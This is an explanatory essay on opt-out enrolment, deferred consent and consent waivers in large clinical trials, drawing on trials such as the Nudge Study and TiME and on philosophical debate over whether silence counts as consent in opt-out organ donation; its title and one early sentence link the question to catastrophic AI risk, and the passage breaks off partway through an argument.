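# Opt-out and deferred consent in large trials, and whether people can opt out of catastrophic AI risk

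## What prior consent does, and the procedures used in its place

Informed consent is agreement that a person gives freely and with enough information before they receive treatment or take part in research. Medical research normally requires it. The Nuremberg Code, a response to Nazi experiments, calls voluntary consent "absolutely essential". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes how the conditions for valid consent grew more demanding in the decades after the 1970s.

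Researchers ordinarily ask people to agree before enrolling them in a trial, which is called prior consent or opt-in consent, but some trials use other procedures. Under opt-out enrolment, researchers tell people about a trial and include everyone who does not object by a stated time or in a stated way. Under deferred consent, used mainly in emergency medicine and the care of newborn babies, they enrol the patient, usually begin the treatment, and ask for agreement afterwards. An ethics committee, the independent panel that must approve research on people, can also waive consent, so that researchers go ahead without asking at all. The question of what people lose when nobody asks them first also applies outside medicine, to exposures such as the risk of a catastrophe from AI, which falls on people whether or not they use AI.

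### Trials that compare ordinary treatments

In a randomised trial, researchers assign each participant a treatment at random. If doctors chose the treatments, they might give one drug mostly to their sicker patients, and a difference in deaths could then be due to how sick the patients were rather than to the drug.

HEAT-PPCI, a British trial, compared two anti-clotting drugs, heparin and bivalirudin, in people having a heart attack. Regulators had approved both drugs and doctors used both as standard treatment, but their prices were very different. According to *Reframing Consent for Clinical Research* (Dickert, Eyal and colleagues, 2017), nobody knew which was safer or worked better. Patients received one of the two at random within minutes of reaching the emergency department.

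Real uncertainty among experts about which treatment is better is called equipoise. It makes randomisation defensible because no patient gets a treatment that doctors already know to be worse. A pragmatic trial compares treatments as doctors use them in ordinary care. *Waiver of informed consent in clinical research*, a 2025 summary of the guidelines, describes such trials as replacing arbitrary selection with random selection, since the patient's treatment would otherwise have depended on the habits of the doctor or hospital. A registry trial is a randomised trial that uses an existing patient registry to find and follow its participants. Some trials randomise whole clinics or hospitals instead of individuals, which is called cluster randomisation.

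Much of what an ethics committee may permit depends on whether the research carries no more than minimal risk. HHS's *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), which contains the main US rules on research with people, defines minimal risk as harm or discomfort no more likely or severe than people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine examinations. Only the risk added by the research counts. O'Rourke, Spector-Bagdady and Wendler give an example in *Waivers and Alterations*, a chapter of an online textbook from the US National Institutes of Health's programme for pragmatic trials. Inserting a heart catheter only to take measurements for a study carries more than minimal risk, but if the patient needed the catheter anyway, using its measurements adds almost no risk.

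By the same reasoning, HEAT-PPCI seems low-risk, even though anti-clotting drugs cause bleeding and can affect whether a patient survives. Dickert and colleagues call the added risk in such a trial relatively low. They also warn that many emergency trials do not qualify as minimal risk, and that ethicists still disagree about how to count the risks of comparing standard treatments.

### The elements of informed consent

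Beauchamp (2017), in *The Idea of a “Standard View” of Informed Consent*, lists the elements on which the usual account rests. For research, five do most of the work. The person must have capacity, meaning the ability to understand and decide. Researchers must disclose what matters, and the person must understand it. The choice must be voluntary. Finally the person must authorise the research, which is more than not minding it: they give permission for this particular thing. (Beauchamp's list also has a recommendation and a decision in favour of it, which fit a doctor proposing treatment better than a researcher proposing a trial.)

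US rules require researchers to explain a study's purpose, procedures, foreseeable risks and alternatives, and to say that a person can refuse, or stop at any time, without penalty.

In practice, prior consent falls furthest short on participants' understanding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many participants do not understand statistics about risk, or do not realise that a trial aims to produce knowledge rather than to treat them. Some philosophers hold that consent without understanding authorises nothing, while others think it is enough that researchers gave the person a fair opportunity to understand. On either view, a signed form is weaker evidence of an informed choice than it looks, so a fair comparison sets the substitutes beside prior consent as hospitals obtain it, with these misunderstandings.

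### The jobs that consent does

Dickert and colleagues break consent into seven functions. Four concern the participant: making the research transparent, letting the person control and authorise their involvement, matching the decision to their values, and protecting their welfare. The other three concern the research system and support public trust, compliance with regulations and the integrity of researchers. The list is useful because a procedure that cannot serve all seven functions may still serve some.

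Control and authorisation share an entry on that list, but a person can have one without the other. Control is the power to stop something from happening. Authorisation makes it acceptable for someone else to do something that would otherwise wrong the person who gives it. A young child's refusal can keep her out of a study, but her agreement cannot justify putting her in, so the researchers also need a parent's permission. Control requires very little of a person, since researchers normally accept a refusal without asking for reasons or checking that the person has understood. Authorisation requires much more, because the person must be competent, free to choose, and have had a fair chance to learn what the study involves. So the opportunity to object can be worth something on its own, even to a person who cannot give valid consent.

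Prior consent also protects participants. Ethics committees weigh risks for participants as a group, but a participant may know something the committee does not. Someone told that an interview will cover past drug use may realise that it would be traumatic for them, and a patient told the reasons for exclusion may realise that one applies to them. If nobody tells these people anything, they cannot use what they know to avoid the risk.

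Beauchamp finds it puzzling that the seven functions of consent do not include respect for autonomy, a person's right to decide about their own life, since the standard account treats it as the whole justification for asking for consent. He suggests that several of the functions amount to respect for autonomy under other names, and concludes that the two approaches support each other. But he defines informed consent as autonomous authorisation, and by that definition even a considerate procedure is not informed consent if it offers only transparency and control.

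The need to preserve public trust cannot fully justify requiring consent either. If doctors gave someone a drug against their will and nobody could ever find out, public trust would survive, but most people would still say the doctors had wronged the patient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises similar objections to every account that bases consent on a single reason. These objections make it more plausible that consent combines several requirements, some stricter than others.

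The HEAT-PPCI investigators did not ask patients for consent beforehand. Dickert and colleagues argue that a brief explanation at the bedside, with a chance to decline, would have served some of the purposes of consent but not others. It would have told patients what was happening and given them control. It might also have strengthened public trust and kept the researchers from presuming to know what their patients wanted. But it would not have shown that the trial fitted a patient's values, and a patient in the middle of a heart attack would not have been able to protect their own interests well. Most importantly, agreement on those terms would not have been valid authorisation.

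Dickert and colleagues consider the gap tolerable when independent reviewers have found the added risk to be low and the two treatments make similar demands of the patient. That is reasonable for two similar drugs, but it relies heavily on the reviewers, because a hurried exchange at the bedside is unlikely to reveal that they have misjudged the risk. People have strong and differing preferences between surgery and tablets, and Dickert and colleagues accept that brief involvement may be inadequate in a trial comparing the two.

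### Why asking first is difficult

Scale is one obstacle to prior consent. LIRE, a US trial of about 250,000 patients, tested whether radiology reports on the lower back would lead to fewer scans, prescriptions and operations if they mentioned how common the same findings are in people without back pain. Neither the researchers nor the radiologists had any contact with the patients. The investigators also feared that patients and doctors who knew of the trial would change their behaviour and spoil the comparison. They obtained a waiver of consent. According to O'Rourke and colleagues, a US federal advisory committee holds that convenience, cost or speed alone cannot make consent impracticable.

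Asking for consent can also skew who takes part. A long consent process favours people who read easily, speak the main language and have time to spare, so the results may not hold for everyone else. *Does Waiver of Informed Consent in Low-Risk Randomised Controlled Trials Improve Research Inclusion?*, a UK review from August 2026, searched a national register for non-emergency trials that had randomised individuals under a waiver. It found nine, all of which aimed to increase cancer screening in deprived or underserved groups, and concluded that waivers made more inclusive designs possible. Nine trials can illustrate the problem, but they are too few to measure how many people a consent process would have excluded.

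In an emergency, treatment may have to start within minutes, and the patient may be unconscious with no relative at hand. Even a patient who is awake may be in pain and frightened. Dickert and colleagues review studies suggesting that patients' decisions to join heart attack trials are rarely well informed. Giving more information does not always help, since a long explanation can overwhelm people and make a trivial risk look serious.

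### Four procedures on one timeline

The procedures differ most in their timing. The table gives the usual pattern for each, and individual trials vary.

| Procedure | When the person is told | When they can refuse | What refusal stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior consent | Before enrolment | Before anything happens, and at any later time | At first, everything the trial would do; later, whatever remains |
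| Opt-out enrolment | Before inclusion, often by letter or poster | Until the deadline, and often afterwards | Inclusion, if the objection arrives in time; in some trials, only the use of data |
| Deferred consent | After enrolment, usually once treatment has begun | From the moment researchers ask | Further trial treatment and follow-up, and often the use of data, but not the treatment already given |
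| Waiver of consent | Never, or through a general notice, or after the trial | Not at all, unless the researchers add an opt-out | Usually nothing |

An opt-out may stop the intervention itself or only the collection and use of a patient's data. *Mechanisms for Notification*, by O'Rourke and Spector-Bagdady, uses STOP CRC, a US trial of bowel cancer screening, as its example of an opt-out. Clinics wrote to patients who were overdue for screening and gave a telephone number for anyone who did not want a test by post. Patients who called were not sent a test kit. *Impact Assessment of the Allergy Fact Checker, a Clinical Decision Support Tool* is a 2026 protocol for a trial of software that helps doctors correct mistaken antibiotic allergies in patients' records. If patients withdraw, the researchers collect no more data about them, and patients can have their earlier data removed if the dataset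 has not yet been locked. But the software affects how doctors prescribe, and a patient's objection to data collection would not obviously change that.

Under deferred consent, researchers ask for permission after the patient has received the drug, so the answer can affect only what happens next and how researchers use the patient's record. Opt-out enrolment lets people refuse beforehand, but it treats silence as permission, which is defensible only under certain conditions.

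A waiver is the furthest from prior consent. The US rules allow one, outside special cases such as public benefit programmes, when five conditions hold:

- the research involves no more than minimal risk;
- researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver;
- if it uses identifiable information or samples, it could not practicably use anonymous ones;
- the waiver will not harm people's rights and welfare;
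- where appropriate, researchers will give participants further information afterwards.

The same conditions govern an "alteration", in which researchers still seek consent but leave out some of the usual elements. A committee that finds the conditions met can therefore choose between a short consent conversation and none. Researchers can still tell people about a study when consent is waived. In REDUCE MRSA, a trial of ways to prevent resistant infections in intensive care, the committee waived consent but required a notice in every patient's room. O’Rourke, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues, in *Notification*, report a recent proposal to make telling people the default, with exceptions where the knowledge would spoil the study or telling them would take too much effort. Such a notice makes the research transparent, but it gives people no control unless it comes with a way to object.

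### How often trials go without consent

Prior consent remains normal even in pragmatic trials, where it is hardest to get. Zhang, Nicholls and colleagues (2021), in *Informed Consent in Pragmatic Trials*, examined 1,988 reports of trials likely to be pragmatic, published between 2014 and 2019. Of these, 85% reported that consent was obtained, 7% reported a waiver or no consent, 1.3% reported consent for one part of the trial but not another, and 6.6% did not mention consent.

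Of the 165 reports that acknowledged missing consent for at least part of the trial, only 76 justified its absence. Twenty-two cited minimal risk and ten said that requiring consent would have made the study infeasible, which are both recognised grounds for omitting it. Another 22 said that the treatments were standard care or followed current guidelines, and six cited the trial's pragmatic aim. International guidance accepts neither of these reasons as sufficient.

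Zhang and colleagues then tested which trial features were associated with not obtaining consent, adjusting for the others. The odds of not obtaining it were about twice as high in trials that began in 2013 or later as in those that began by 2010, and about twice as high in trials whose authors called them pragmatic as in other trials. They were three times as high in health services research as in trials of treatment, and four times as high in trials run only in the United States or Canada as in those run only in low- and middle-income countries. Cluster trials of measures that reach a whole group, such as posters in a waiting room, had eight times the odds of individually randomised trials, which is unsurprising because individual patients cannot decline such measures. But the odds were also twice those of individually randomised trials in cluster trials whose treatments went to individuals,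 even though the researchers could probably have asked each person for consent.

These figures count trials whose reports never mentioned consent as trials without it, but the overall pattern was similar when Zhang and colleagues left those reports out. The rise over time is less certain, because two other reviews they discuss, of 500 highly cited trials and of 103 trials, found no change. However, both compared publication dates only a few years apart and could have missed a slow increase. Registry trials seem to go without prior consent much more often. In *Registry-based randomised controlled trials*, a 2024 systematic review, only seven of 24 trials sought consent before randomisation.

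Few trials in Zhang and colleagues' sample used, or at least reported, a procedure between full consent and none at all. Only 53 described an alternative, usually an electronic form, and the review did not count deferred consent separately. Fourteen used a simple opt-out. Researchers reported obtaining consent in five of those trials and not obtaining it in the other nine.

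## How opt-out enrolment works in pragmatic and registry trials

In opt-out enrolment, researchers search medical records or a registry for people who fit the trial, send each of them a notice with a way to object, and wait for a set period. They then enrol everyone who has not objected, and remove anyone who objects later. They also have to settle practical questions, such as what to do when a letter comes back undelivered, and their decisions affect both who ends up in the trial and what an objection can achieve.

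### The Nudge Study

The Nudge Study was a US trial of text messages that reminded people to refill their prescriptions for heart disease, diabetes and related conditions. *Leave me out* (Sandy, Glorioso and colleagues, 2021) describes the trial's opt-out procedure in unusual detail. Researchers searched the electronic records of two Denver health systems for patients with at least one of these conditions and a prescription to treat it. One system, Denver Health, serves many poor and uninsured people and sees about a quarter of the city's residents. The other treats military veterans. The researchers excluded people who spoke neither English nor Spanish, lived outside Colorado, or had records without the contact details the trial needed.

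Between August 2019 and June 2020, the researchers mailed packets to 9,444 patients. Each packet held a cover letter signed by the lead researcher at that health system, a sheet of questions and answers, an opt-out form, an anonymous survey for people who opted out, and a stamped envelope, along with a phone number and email address for questions. The packets were in the language listed in the patient's record, or in both English and Spanish if the record listed none. Patients had four weeks to return the form, and the researchers enrolled everyone whose form had not arrived by the printed deadline. If a form arrived late, they removed the patient that day, but the patient might already have received some of the messages.

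The postal service returned 398 packets as undeliverable. The researchers excluded those patients, but did not count them as opt-outs, because people who never received the notice had no chance to object. All but two were Denver Health patients, so the exclusion removed 5.2% of the people approached at that safety-net system and 0.1% of the veterans. People with unstable addresses are probably over-represented among those removed, which makes the trial a little less representative of them. The exclusion also covered only patients whose packets came back, and Sandy and colleagues could not tell whether the others had read theirs.

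That left 9,046 people, of whom 906 (10.0%) opted out. The remaining 8,140 were 86.2% of everyone the researchers had written to.

Veterans opted out more often than Denver Health patients (20.2% against 7.5%). Sandy and colleagues found a larger difference by age. After adjusting for health system and other characteristics, people over 80 were about five times as likely to opt out as people aged 50 or under. Black patients were 32% less likely to opt out than white patients, and Hispanic patients 43% less likely. Sandy and colleagues welcome the lower opt-out rates among Black and Hispanic patients because trials have often enrolled too few people from minority groups. But the rates would also be lower if those patients had been less likely to open the packet or had found the form harder to return.

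Of the people who opted out, 451 (about half) also returned the survey. Their most common reason was that the study would take too much time (46.6%). Another 19.5% said they did not need reminders, and 18.6% were uncomfortable with the technology. Fewer worried about privacy (10.9%) or risks to their health (8.4%), and only 6.9% said they did not trust the researchers. The worry about time is surprising for a trial of text messages. Sandy and colleagues suggest that a plain description of how little the study required might have persuaded some of these people to stay in. The survey may understate distrust, because people who distrust researchers may also be unwilling to fill in their surveys.

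Sandy and colleagues compare their 10% opt-out rate with the rates in two earlier studies that used posted opt-out notices. In a study of bowel cancer screening, which gave people three weeks to object, 2.5% opted out. In a texting campaign to help people stop smoking, which gave them two weeks, 1% did. A longer window may produce more objections, but the studies differed in too many other ways to tell.

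### Opting out when the clinic is randomised

Patients who returned the Nudge Study's opt-out form in time avoided both the messages and the research. Opting out has less effect when researchers have randomised the practice of a whole clinic.

The TiME trial (Time to Reduce Mortality in End-Stage Renal Disease) tested whether longer dialysis sessions help people with kidney failure live longer. The trial, described by Rethinking Clinical Trials in *UH3 Project*, enrolled 7,035 patients new to dialysis at 266 facilities belonging to two large companies. Half of the facilities, chosen at random, adopted a default session of at least four and a quarter hours for new patients. The rest set session lengths as they always had. Past data suggested that sessions at these facilities would average about three and a half hours, according to Largent, Joffe and colleagues (2024) in *The ethical value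 of consulting community members in non-emergency trials*. The longer default could so mean an extra 45 minutes attached to a machine at every session.

The TiME Trial (2013) ran under a waiver of consent, but patients received an information sheet. New patients read in the sheet that they would be included "unless you choose not to participate", and that they could call a free phone number if they did not want their data reported to the researchers. Calling did not change the length of their sessions. A separate answer advised patients who objected to sessions of at least four and a quarter hours to talk to their doctor. The doctor could prescribe a shorter session for any patient, but the facility would still send that patient's data to the trial. To avoid both the longer sessions and the research, a patient had to persuade the doctor and make the phone call.

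The trial also kept receiving data on patients who transferred to another facility owned by the same company, even one outside the trial, unless they called the number to opt out. Patients at the comparison facilities could opt out only of data collection, because the trial did not affect their treatment.

The sheet's main wording is therefore misleading for patients at the facilities with longer sessions. It offered a choice not to participate, but the opt-out covered only their data, and the randomised default still applied to them. Each patient's doctor could override that default, however, which turned out to matter a great deal. The investigators stopped the trial after a median follow-up of 1.1 years because session lengths in the two groups differed too little. Largent and colleagues report that some kidney doctors saw no need for longer sessions, but that the trial team attributed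 the small difference mainly to patients' own reluctance to stay longer than others at the same facility. Patients evidently had some power to refuse longer sessions, but through ordinary medical care rather than the trial's opt-out. Largent and colleagues think that consulting patients before the trial might have led to a better design.

Some treatments make individual opt-out impossible. SUNSET-ICU, another trial that Largent and colleagues discuss, compared staffing an intensive care unit at night with and without a specialist in the building. The researchers randomised blocks of seven nights. They could have told patients about the study at the outset, but they could not have let individuals opt out, because everyone in the unit on a given night shared the same staff.

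### Registry trials

Using a patient registry does not determine how researchers ask for consent, and registry trials in the Nordic countries have done so very differently.

TASTE tested whether sucking out the blood clot before reopening a blocked artery would save the lives of people having a heart attack. Doctors in Sweden, Iceland and Denmark randomised 7,244 patients through a Swedish registry of heart procedures. They used a shortened form of prior consent, asking patients for spoken consent before randomisation and written confirmation within 24 hours.

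In the Danish trial NUDGE-FLU, researchers did not ask participants for consent. They randomised 964,870 people aged 65 or over to ordinary care or to one of several electronic letters encouraging flu vaccination, then used national registries to see who had been vaccinated. Asking for consent would have been hard in this design, because a letter inviting people to join a study of flu vaccination would itself remind them about flu vaccination. The stakes were also much lower than in TASTE, where heart attack patients underwent procedures on their arteries, because anyone who disliked the NUDGE-FLU letter could ignore it.

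Consent can also differ between parts of the same study. Swedish law lets researchers use data from national quality registries, which track the results of health care, without separate consent for each study, although patients may opt out. *The Surprise Question and Health-Related Quality of Life in Patients on Hemodialysis*, a Swedish study of people on dialysis, used registry data on 442 patients under this rule. But the researchers asked for written consent from the patients they invited to fill in questionnaires about their quality of life, and 282 of 387 agreed. The study assigned no treatments. In a registry trial, the right to keep their data out of research would not by itself give patients any say over which treatment they were randomised to.

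Reports do not always make clear which consent procedure researchers used. *Feasibility of Symptom monitoring WIth Feedback Trial (SWIFT) for adults on hemodialysis* describes an Australian pilot in which 226 people on dialysis completed questionnaires. According to its ethics statement, participants gave informed consent and also received written information and the opportunity to opt out. It is unclear from this whether a patient who neither consented nor opted out would have been in the trial.

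### Opting out of being contacted

Several randomised studies have compared "opt-in" with "opt-out" recruitment, but most of them tested opting out of being contacted, not opt-out enrolment. The researchers still asked everyone who hadn't opted out for consent in the ordinary way.

*Recruiting patients to medical research* (Junghans, Feder and colleagues, 2005) reports the first of these comparisons, with 510 angina patients from two general practices in and around London. Each received a letter inviting them to join an observational study. Patients in the opt-in group had to reply if they were interested, and got one reminder. Patients in the opt-out group learned that a researcher would phone them after two weeks unless they declined. All participants gave written consent at the clinic. The opt-out approach recruited 50% of patients and the opt-in approach 38%.

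Opt-out recruitment also brought in sicker patients. Among participants in the opt-out group, 20% had significant limits on their daily activity, compared with 9% in the opt-in group, and more were being treated for angina (82% against 69%). Junghans and colleagues argue that opting in may be a burden for willing patients, especially if they are unwell. A study of angina that attracts mostly healthier patients will make the disease look less serious than it is.

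Later comparisons covered other conditions:

- Trial Forge's *Opt-out rather than opt-in consent* summarises a 2006 study by Trevena, set within an Australian trial of a decision aid for bowel cancer screening.
- Shah, Coratti and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of opt-in versus opt-out framing on trial recruitment*, emailed people with peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the legs, about a trial of an exercise programme.
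- Mehta, Teel and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economic Framing for Enrollment and Retention of Patients*, invited patients at a practice in Philadelphia to monitor their blood pressure at home.
- *Effect of Opt-In vs Opt-Out Framing on Enrollment* reports a comparison within a COVID-19 testing programme.

| Study | Outcome | Opt-in | Opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angina (Junghans and colleagues) | Attended the clinic and consented | 96 of 252 (38%) | 128 of 258 (50%) |
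| Bowel cancer screening (Trevena, in Trial Forge) | Joined the trial | 46.7% of 92 | 66.6% of 60 |
| Peripheral artery disease (Shah and colleagues) | Joined the trial | 39 of 3,909 (1.0%) | 45 of 1,267 (3.6%) |
| Blood pressure (Mehta and colleagues) | Consented to monitoring | 58 of 171 (33.9%) | 63 of 168 (37.5%) |
| COVID-19 testing (*Effect of Opt-In vs Opt-Out Framing on Enrollment*) | Joined the programme | 256 of 1,173 (21.8%) | 156 of 586 (26.6%) |

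The opt-out group did better every time, but it is hard to say why. In the angina study, the researchers phoned people who had not replied in the opt-out group but not those in the opt-in group. Shah and colleagues did the same, sending their opt-in group only a single email, and acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the wording from that of the phone call. *Patient perspectives on use of electronic health records for research recruitment* cites a large systematic review that found, with high certainty, that phoning people who ignore a posted invitation increases enrolment.

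The blood pressure study is the most useful here because both groups could receive similar recruitment calls. The opt-out group also received a blood pressure monitor in advance, which the researchers expected to help. Even so, the difference between the groups was only 3.6 percentage points and was not statistically significant. This suggests that much of the apparent advantage of opt-out recruitment comes from the calls. The evidence is far from conclusive because the study was small and its results are compatible with a true difference of up to 12 points, about the size of the gap in the angina study. An earlier study by Mehta's group found a significant benefit from opt-out framing among heart attack patients, as Cardiovascular News reported in *An “opt-out” approach may encourage more patient participation in research*.

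Trevena's result is even weaker. A change in Australian legislation forced the researchers to switch from opt-out to opt-in partway through to keep their ethical approval, so the groups are uneven. Trial Forge rates the certainty of the evidence as low.

The extra recruits may also be less committed. The University of Pennsylvania's *Recruitment Strategies to Promote Ongoing Participation in a Diabetes Self-Management Intervention* describes a diabetes trial in which opt-out framing nearly tripled enrolment, to 38%, but patients who had opted in stuck to the programme better. Shah and colleagues found no such drop in adherence. Their opt-out participants sent in step counts for 92% of days, against 86% for those who had opted in.

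A separate problem is that Shah and colleagues' opt-out email presented participation as part of the standard of care. An invitation worded this way is likely to add to the common confusion between research and treatment, even if the researchers ask for proper consent later.

None of these studies measures the effect of enrolling people who do not reply, which is much larger, almost by definition. The Nudge Study enrolled 90% of the people whose packets did not come back. In the bowel cancer screening study that Sandy and colleagues cite, 2.5% of people opted out under one procedure, while only 23.1% opted in under the other. Most people do not reply to letters from researchers, so the number who take part depends largely on whether a trial enrols people who do not respond.

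The angina study gives a rough idea of how many people who do not reply to an opt-out letter would refuse if asked. Of the 258 patients in its opt-out group, 50 declined after the letter, 14 could not be reached by phone, and 151 made appointments. The remaining 40 or so did not object to the letter but made no appointment when asked. Under opt-out enrolment, they would all have been participants. The proportion might be smaller in a less demanding trial, since going to a clinic is more trouble than receiving text messages, but clearly some people who ignore a letter do not want to take part.

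The difference also affects how to read research on public attitudes. In *Patient perspectives on use of electronic health records for research recruitment*, most focus group patients expected to find both opt-in and opt-out acceptable, and noted that both let people make their own decisions. But they were discussing how researchers should first contact patients, so their answers don't show that they would accept being enrolled in a trial unless they objected.

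### What the rules allow

US rules treat opt-out enrolment as an alteration of consent, so it must meet the same five conditions as a full waiver. Largent and colleagues object to treating the two alike, because an opt-out generally lets people decide whether to take part and a waiver does not. They also report that committees reviewing the same study can reach different decisions about a waiver.

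Trials of drugs and medical devices in the US must also satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Its regulations long allowed researchers to omit consent only in special circumstances such as emergencies. A rule issued in December 2023 and in force since January 2024 also lets committees waive or alter consent in minimal-risk trials, under conditions matching the five above. A trial of a new drug will rarely qualify, but a comparison of approved products that doctors already use interchangeably may, if the committee accepts that randomisation adds almost no risk.

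International guidance sets similar conditions. The Ottawa Statement, which covers cluster trials, permits a waiver or alteration of consent if the research would not be feasible otherwise and poses no more than minimal risk. The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences also requires the research to have important social value.

The European Union is stricter about medicines. Article 30 of its Clinical Trials Regulation lets researchers obtain consent by "simplified means" in some cluster trials. Researchers must inform people before including them, and the law then treats anyone who does not object as having consented. But the trial must take place in a single member state, carry little added risk, use authorised medicines as licensed, and involve no interventions beyond standard treatment. A trial that randomises individual patients between two medicines needs ordinary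 consent, except in emergencies. The regulation does not apply to trials of text messages, screening letters or dialysis schedules, which fall under national law.

The United Kingdom's amended regulations on trials of medicines, which came into force on 28 April 2026, allow simplified consent in low-risk cluster trials. Other kinds of trial depend mainly on ethical review and confidentiality law. Confidentiality law affects the first step of an opt-out procedure, because researchers in England and Wales who are not part of a patient's care team generally need either consent or special legal approval to search identifiable records for people to write to.

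Australia has the most explicit rules for opt-out enrolment. Its National Statement on Ethical Conduct in Human Research treats opt-out as distinct from a waiver and reserves it for projects so large and significant that explicit consent is impractical. The research must be low-risk, and the public interest in it must substantially outweigh the public interest in privacy. Researchers must also show that the project would suffer without near-complete participation. They have to make reasonable attempts to inform everyone, provide a way to ask questions and decline, and allow reasonable time to do so. A committee cannot approve an opt-out that the law prohibits.

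## When silence counts as consent

In some cluster trials, European law treats people who do not object as having consented. Whether they really have is a moral question. If ignoring a letter about the trial isn't consent, researchers have enrolled people without their permission and need some other defence. Philosophers have mostly discussed this question in debates about organ donation. In countries such as Austria and Spain, residents count as donors after death unless they register an objection.

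### Tacit, presumed, hypothetical and normative consent

The standard example comes from the philosopher A. John Simmons's *Tacit Consent and Political Obligation* (1976). At the end of a board meeting, the chairman announces that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday and that attendance is mandatory. He asks whether anyone objects, and nobody speaks. Simmons holds that the members have agreed to the change and have a duty to attend.

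This is tacit consent, which some authors call implicit consent. Simmons's *Consent*, an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998), defines it as consent that people give by actions or omissions that amount to a real choice in a clear and uncoerced situation. It is actual consent, because the members did agree, by staying silent. Even a member who hated the new time but stayed silent to avoid being the only one to object consented.

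Now suppose that one member missed the meeting. The chairman might still appeal to her consent in other ways:

- Presumed consent is an assumption that she agrees, made without any sign from her, perhaps because most members usually do. It may be false.
- Hypothetical consent is consent that she would have given in other circumstances. Simmons distinguishes what a fully rational person would agree to, what she would have agreed to if pressed for an answer, and what she would have agreed to had she been able. He thinks only the last can justify anything as consent, as when doctors treat an unconscious accident victim. The others really show that the plan is a good or acceptable one.
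- Normative consent applies if she ought to agree, so that others may treat her as if she had. Perhaps the board has to meet on Tuesday to pay its staff on time, and coming would cost her nothing. What she would actually have said is irrelevant.

People often call opt-out organ donation "presumed consent". In *Normative consent and opt-out organ donation* (2010), the political philosopher Ben Saunders objects that this term confuses the policy with one possible but weak justification for it. Some people who have not opted out have never heard of the scheme, and others are undecided.

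### Saunders's argument that silence is actual consent

In the same article, Saunders wrote that he knew of nobody who thought that failing to opt out was enough to show actual consent. Two years later he defended a version of that view himself. Saunders (2012), in *Opt-out organ donation without presumptions*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Consent is something people do, not a feeling of approval. Either a person has done it or they haven't, so there is nothing to presume.
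2. No particular act is naturally the act of consenting. The state can decide which acts count, such as carrying a donor card or signing a register.
3. Staying silent can be one of these acts, as it is in the boardroom.
4. The state can therefore decree that people consent to donation by not registering an objection, provided that it has told them so clearly and that objecting is not unreasonably costly.
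5. Where those conditions hold, people who have not objected have actually consented, and surgeons may use their organs.

The first premise is the most contentious. *Consent ain't anything*, by the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci, quotes Saunders as saying that people's "intentions are irrelevant to what they in fact did". If a doctor tells a patient to hold still for an injection and the patient doesn't pull away, Saunders thinks the patient has consented.

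De Wispelaere, in *Tacitly opting out of organ donation* (2012), thinks this goes too far. On this view, a consent procedure should be "minimally approval-tracking", meaning that what people do under it matches what they really want often enough, for example more than half the time. Saunders replies in *Opt-out donation and tacit consent* (2011, online ahead of the printed exchange) that this requirement is not obviously necessary and that opt-out schemes can meet it anyway.

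Saunders is probably right that opt-out procedures can track approval, because a threshold of 50% is low. In the London angina study, enrolling everyone who did not object to the letter would have matched most people's wishes, though apparently not those of the 40 or so who later made no appointment. Approval-tracking measures how well a procedure works for a group, so a good score does not show that any particular person agreed.

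Di Nucci has a different objection. Anna and Lena, two Austrians, read in a Sunday newspaper that their country has introduced opt-out donation. Anna decides to remain a donor, while Lena wants to read more before making up her mind. Both die in a car crash the next morning. They behaved identically, but it is hard to believe that Lena consented. If consent has to be intentional, as Simmons also thinks, the state must guess which people meant their silence as a yes, which brings back the presumption that Saunders wanted to get rid of.

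Di Nucci proposes that people consent if they do not dissent and had real access to dissent, so consent requires neither an act nor an attitude. To have real access, they must have been able to read the notice, the institution must have made a reasonable effort to inform them, and they must have had enough time. Even Anna has not consented by this standard, because one evening was too short. Di Nucci accepts that this may seem odd.

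### MacKay's objection about understanding

*Opt-out and consent* (MacKay, 2015) makes what has become the main objection to Saunders's argument. MacKay agrees that silence can be valid consent, but argues that consenting means authorising something, which people cannot do unknowingly. A clear public announcement is therefore not enough unless each silent person also understands that their silence counts as a yes.

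MacKay gives the example of Peter, a 45-year-old Austrian who saw some of the government's advertisements about organ donation but did not follow them closely enough to realise that doing nothing makes him a donor. After an accident leaves him brain-dead, surgeons remove his organs. The surgeons have obeyed the law, but it seems very strange to say that Peter agreed.

Many people may be in Peter's position. MacKay cites a European survey in which only 28% of people knew their country's rules on donation and transplantation, and only 19% did in Austria. These figures may exaggerate the problem, since people can know that silence makes them donors without feeling that they know "the rules". Researchers running a trial can write to each person, which governments often do not do, although a letter does not guarantee awareness.

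Saunders had anticipated this objection and replied that ignorance of the law is no excuse. MacKay answers that the maxim settles whether someone has broken the law, not whether Peter gave morally valid consent.

Saunders (2016), in *Understanding (and) consent*, then distinguishes the claim that people who do not understand have not consented at all from the claim that they have consented, but not validly. He rejects the first, which he takes MacKay to hold, and questions the second. For practical purposes, however, the second is enough to defeat Saunders's argument, because if Peter gave invalid consent, the surgeons still did not have his permission.

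Peter seems to fail even a modest standard of understanding. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* argues that people need to understand only that they are giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what they are consenting to. Peter does not know that he is giving consent.

The philosopher Terence Edward, in *Unintentional Consent*, offers Saunders some support. He imagines a board member who daydreams through the chairman's announcement. Her colleagues might well tell her afterwards that she consented by not objecting. Edward thinks this is a real case of unintentional consent, because she could have listened and is responsible for not listening. But she chose to join the board, and Edward suggests that joining might include accepting a rule that silence counts as consent, whereas a patient who gets a letter from a researcher has not accepted any such rule.

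Saunders (2023), in *Opt-out, mandated choice and informed consent*, concedes that tacit consent may be uninformed where governments have done too little to educate people. He regards this as a fault in how some countries run their schemes rather than in opt-out itself, and suggests sending every individual information and a form. He also points out that active consent can be uninformed, since people often tick boxes accepting cookies or software licences without reading them. This is a fair point, given how poorly many trial participants understand the forms they sign, although people who tick a box at least know they have been asked something.

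### Gill's argument from mistakes

Some defenders of opt-out donation argue that it does not need actual consent at all.

An organ donation policy can lead to two kinds of mistake. Surgeons may take organs from someone who did not want to donate, or fail to take them from someone who did. *Presumed consent, autonomy, and organ donation* (Gill, 2004) argues that an opt-out policy would respect autonomy better than the American opt-in system. *Fewer Mistakes and Presumed Consent* (Zambrano, 2021) calls this the Fewer Mistakes Argument. It holds that governments should choose the policy that goes against the fewest people's wishes, and that this favors opt-out because most Americans wish to donate.

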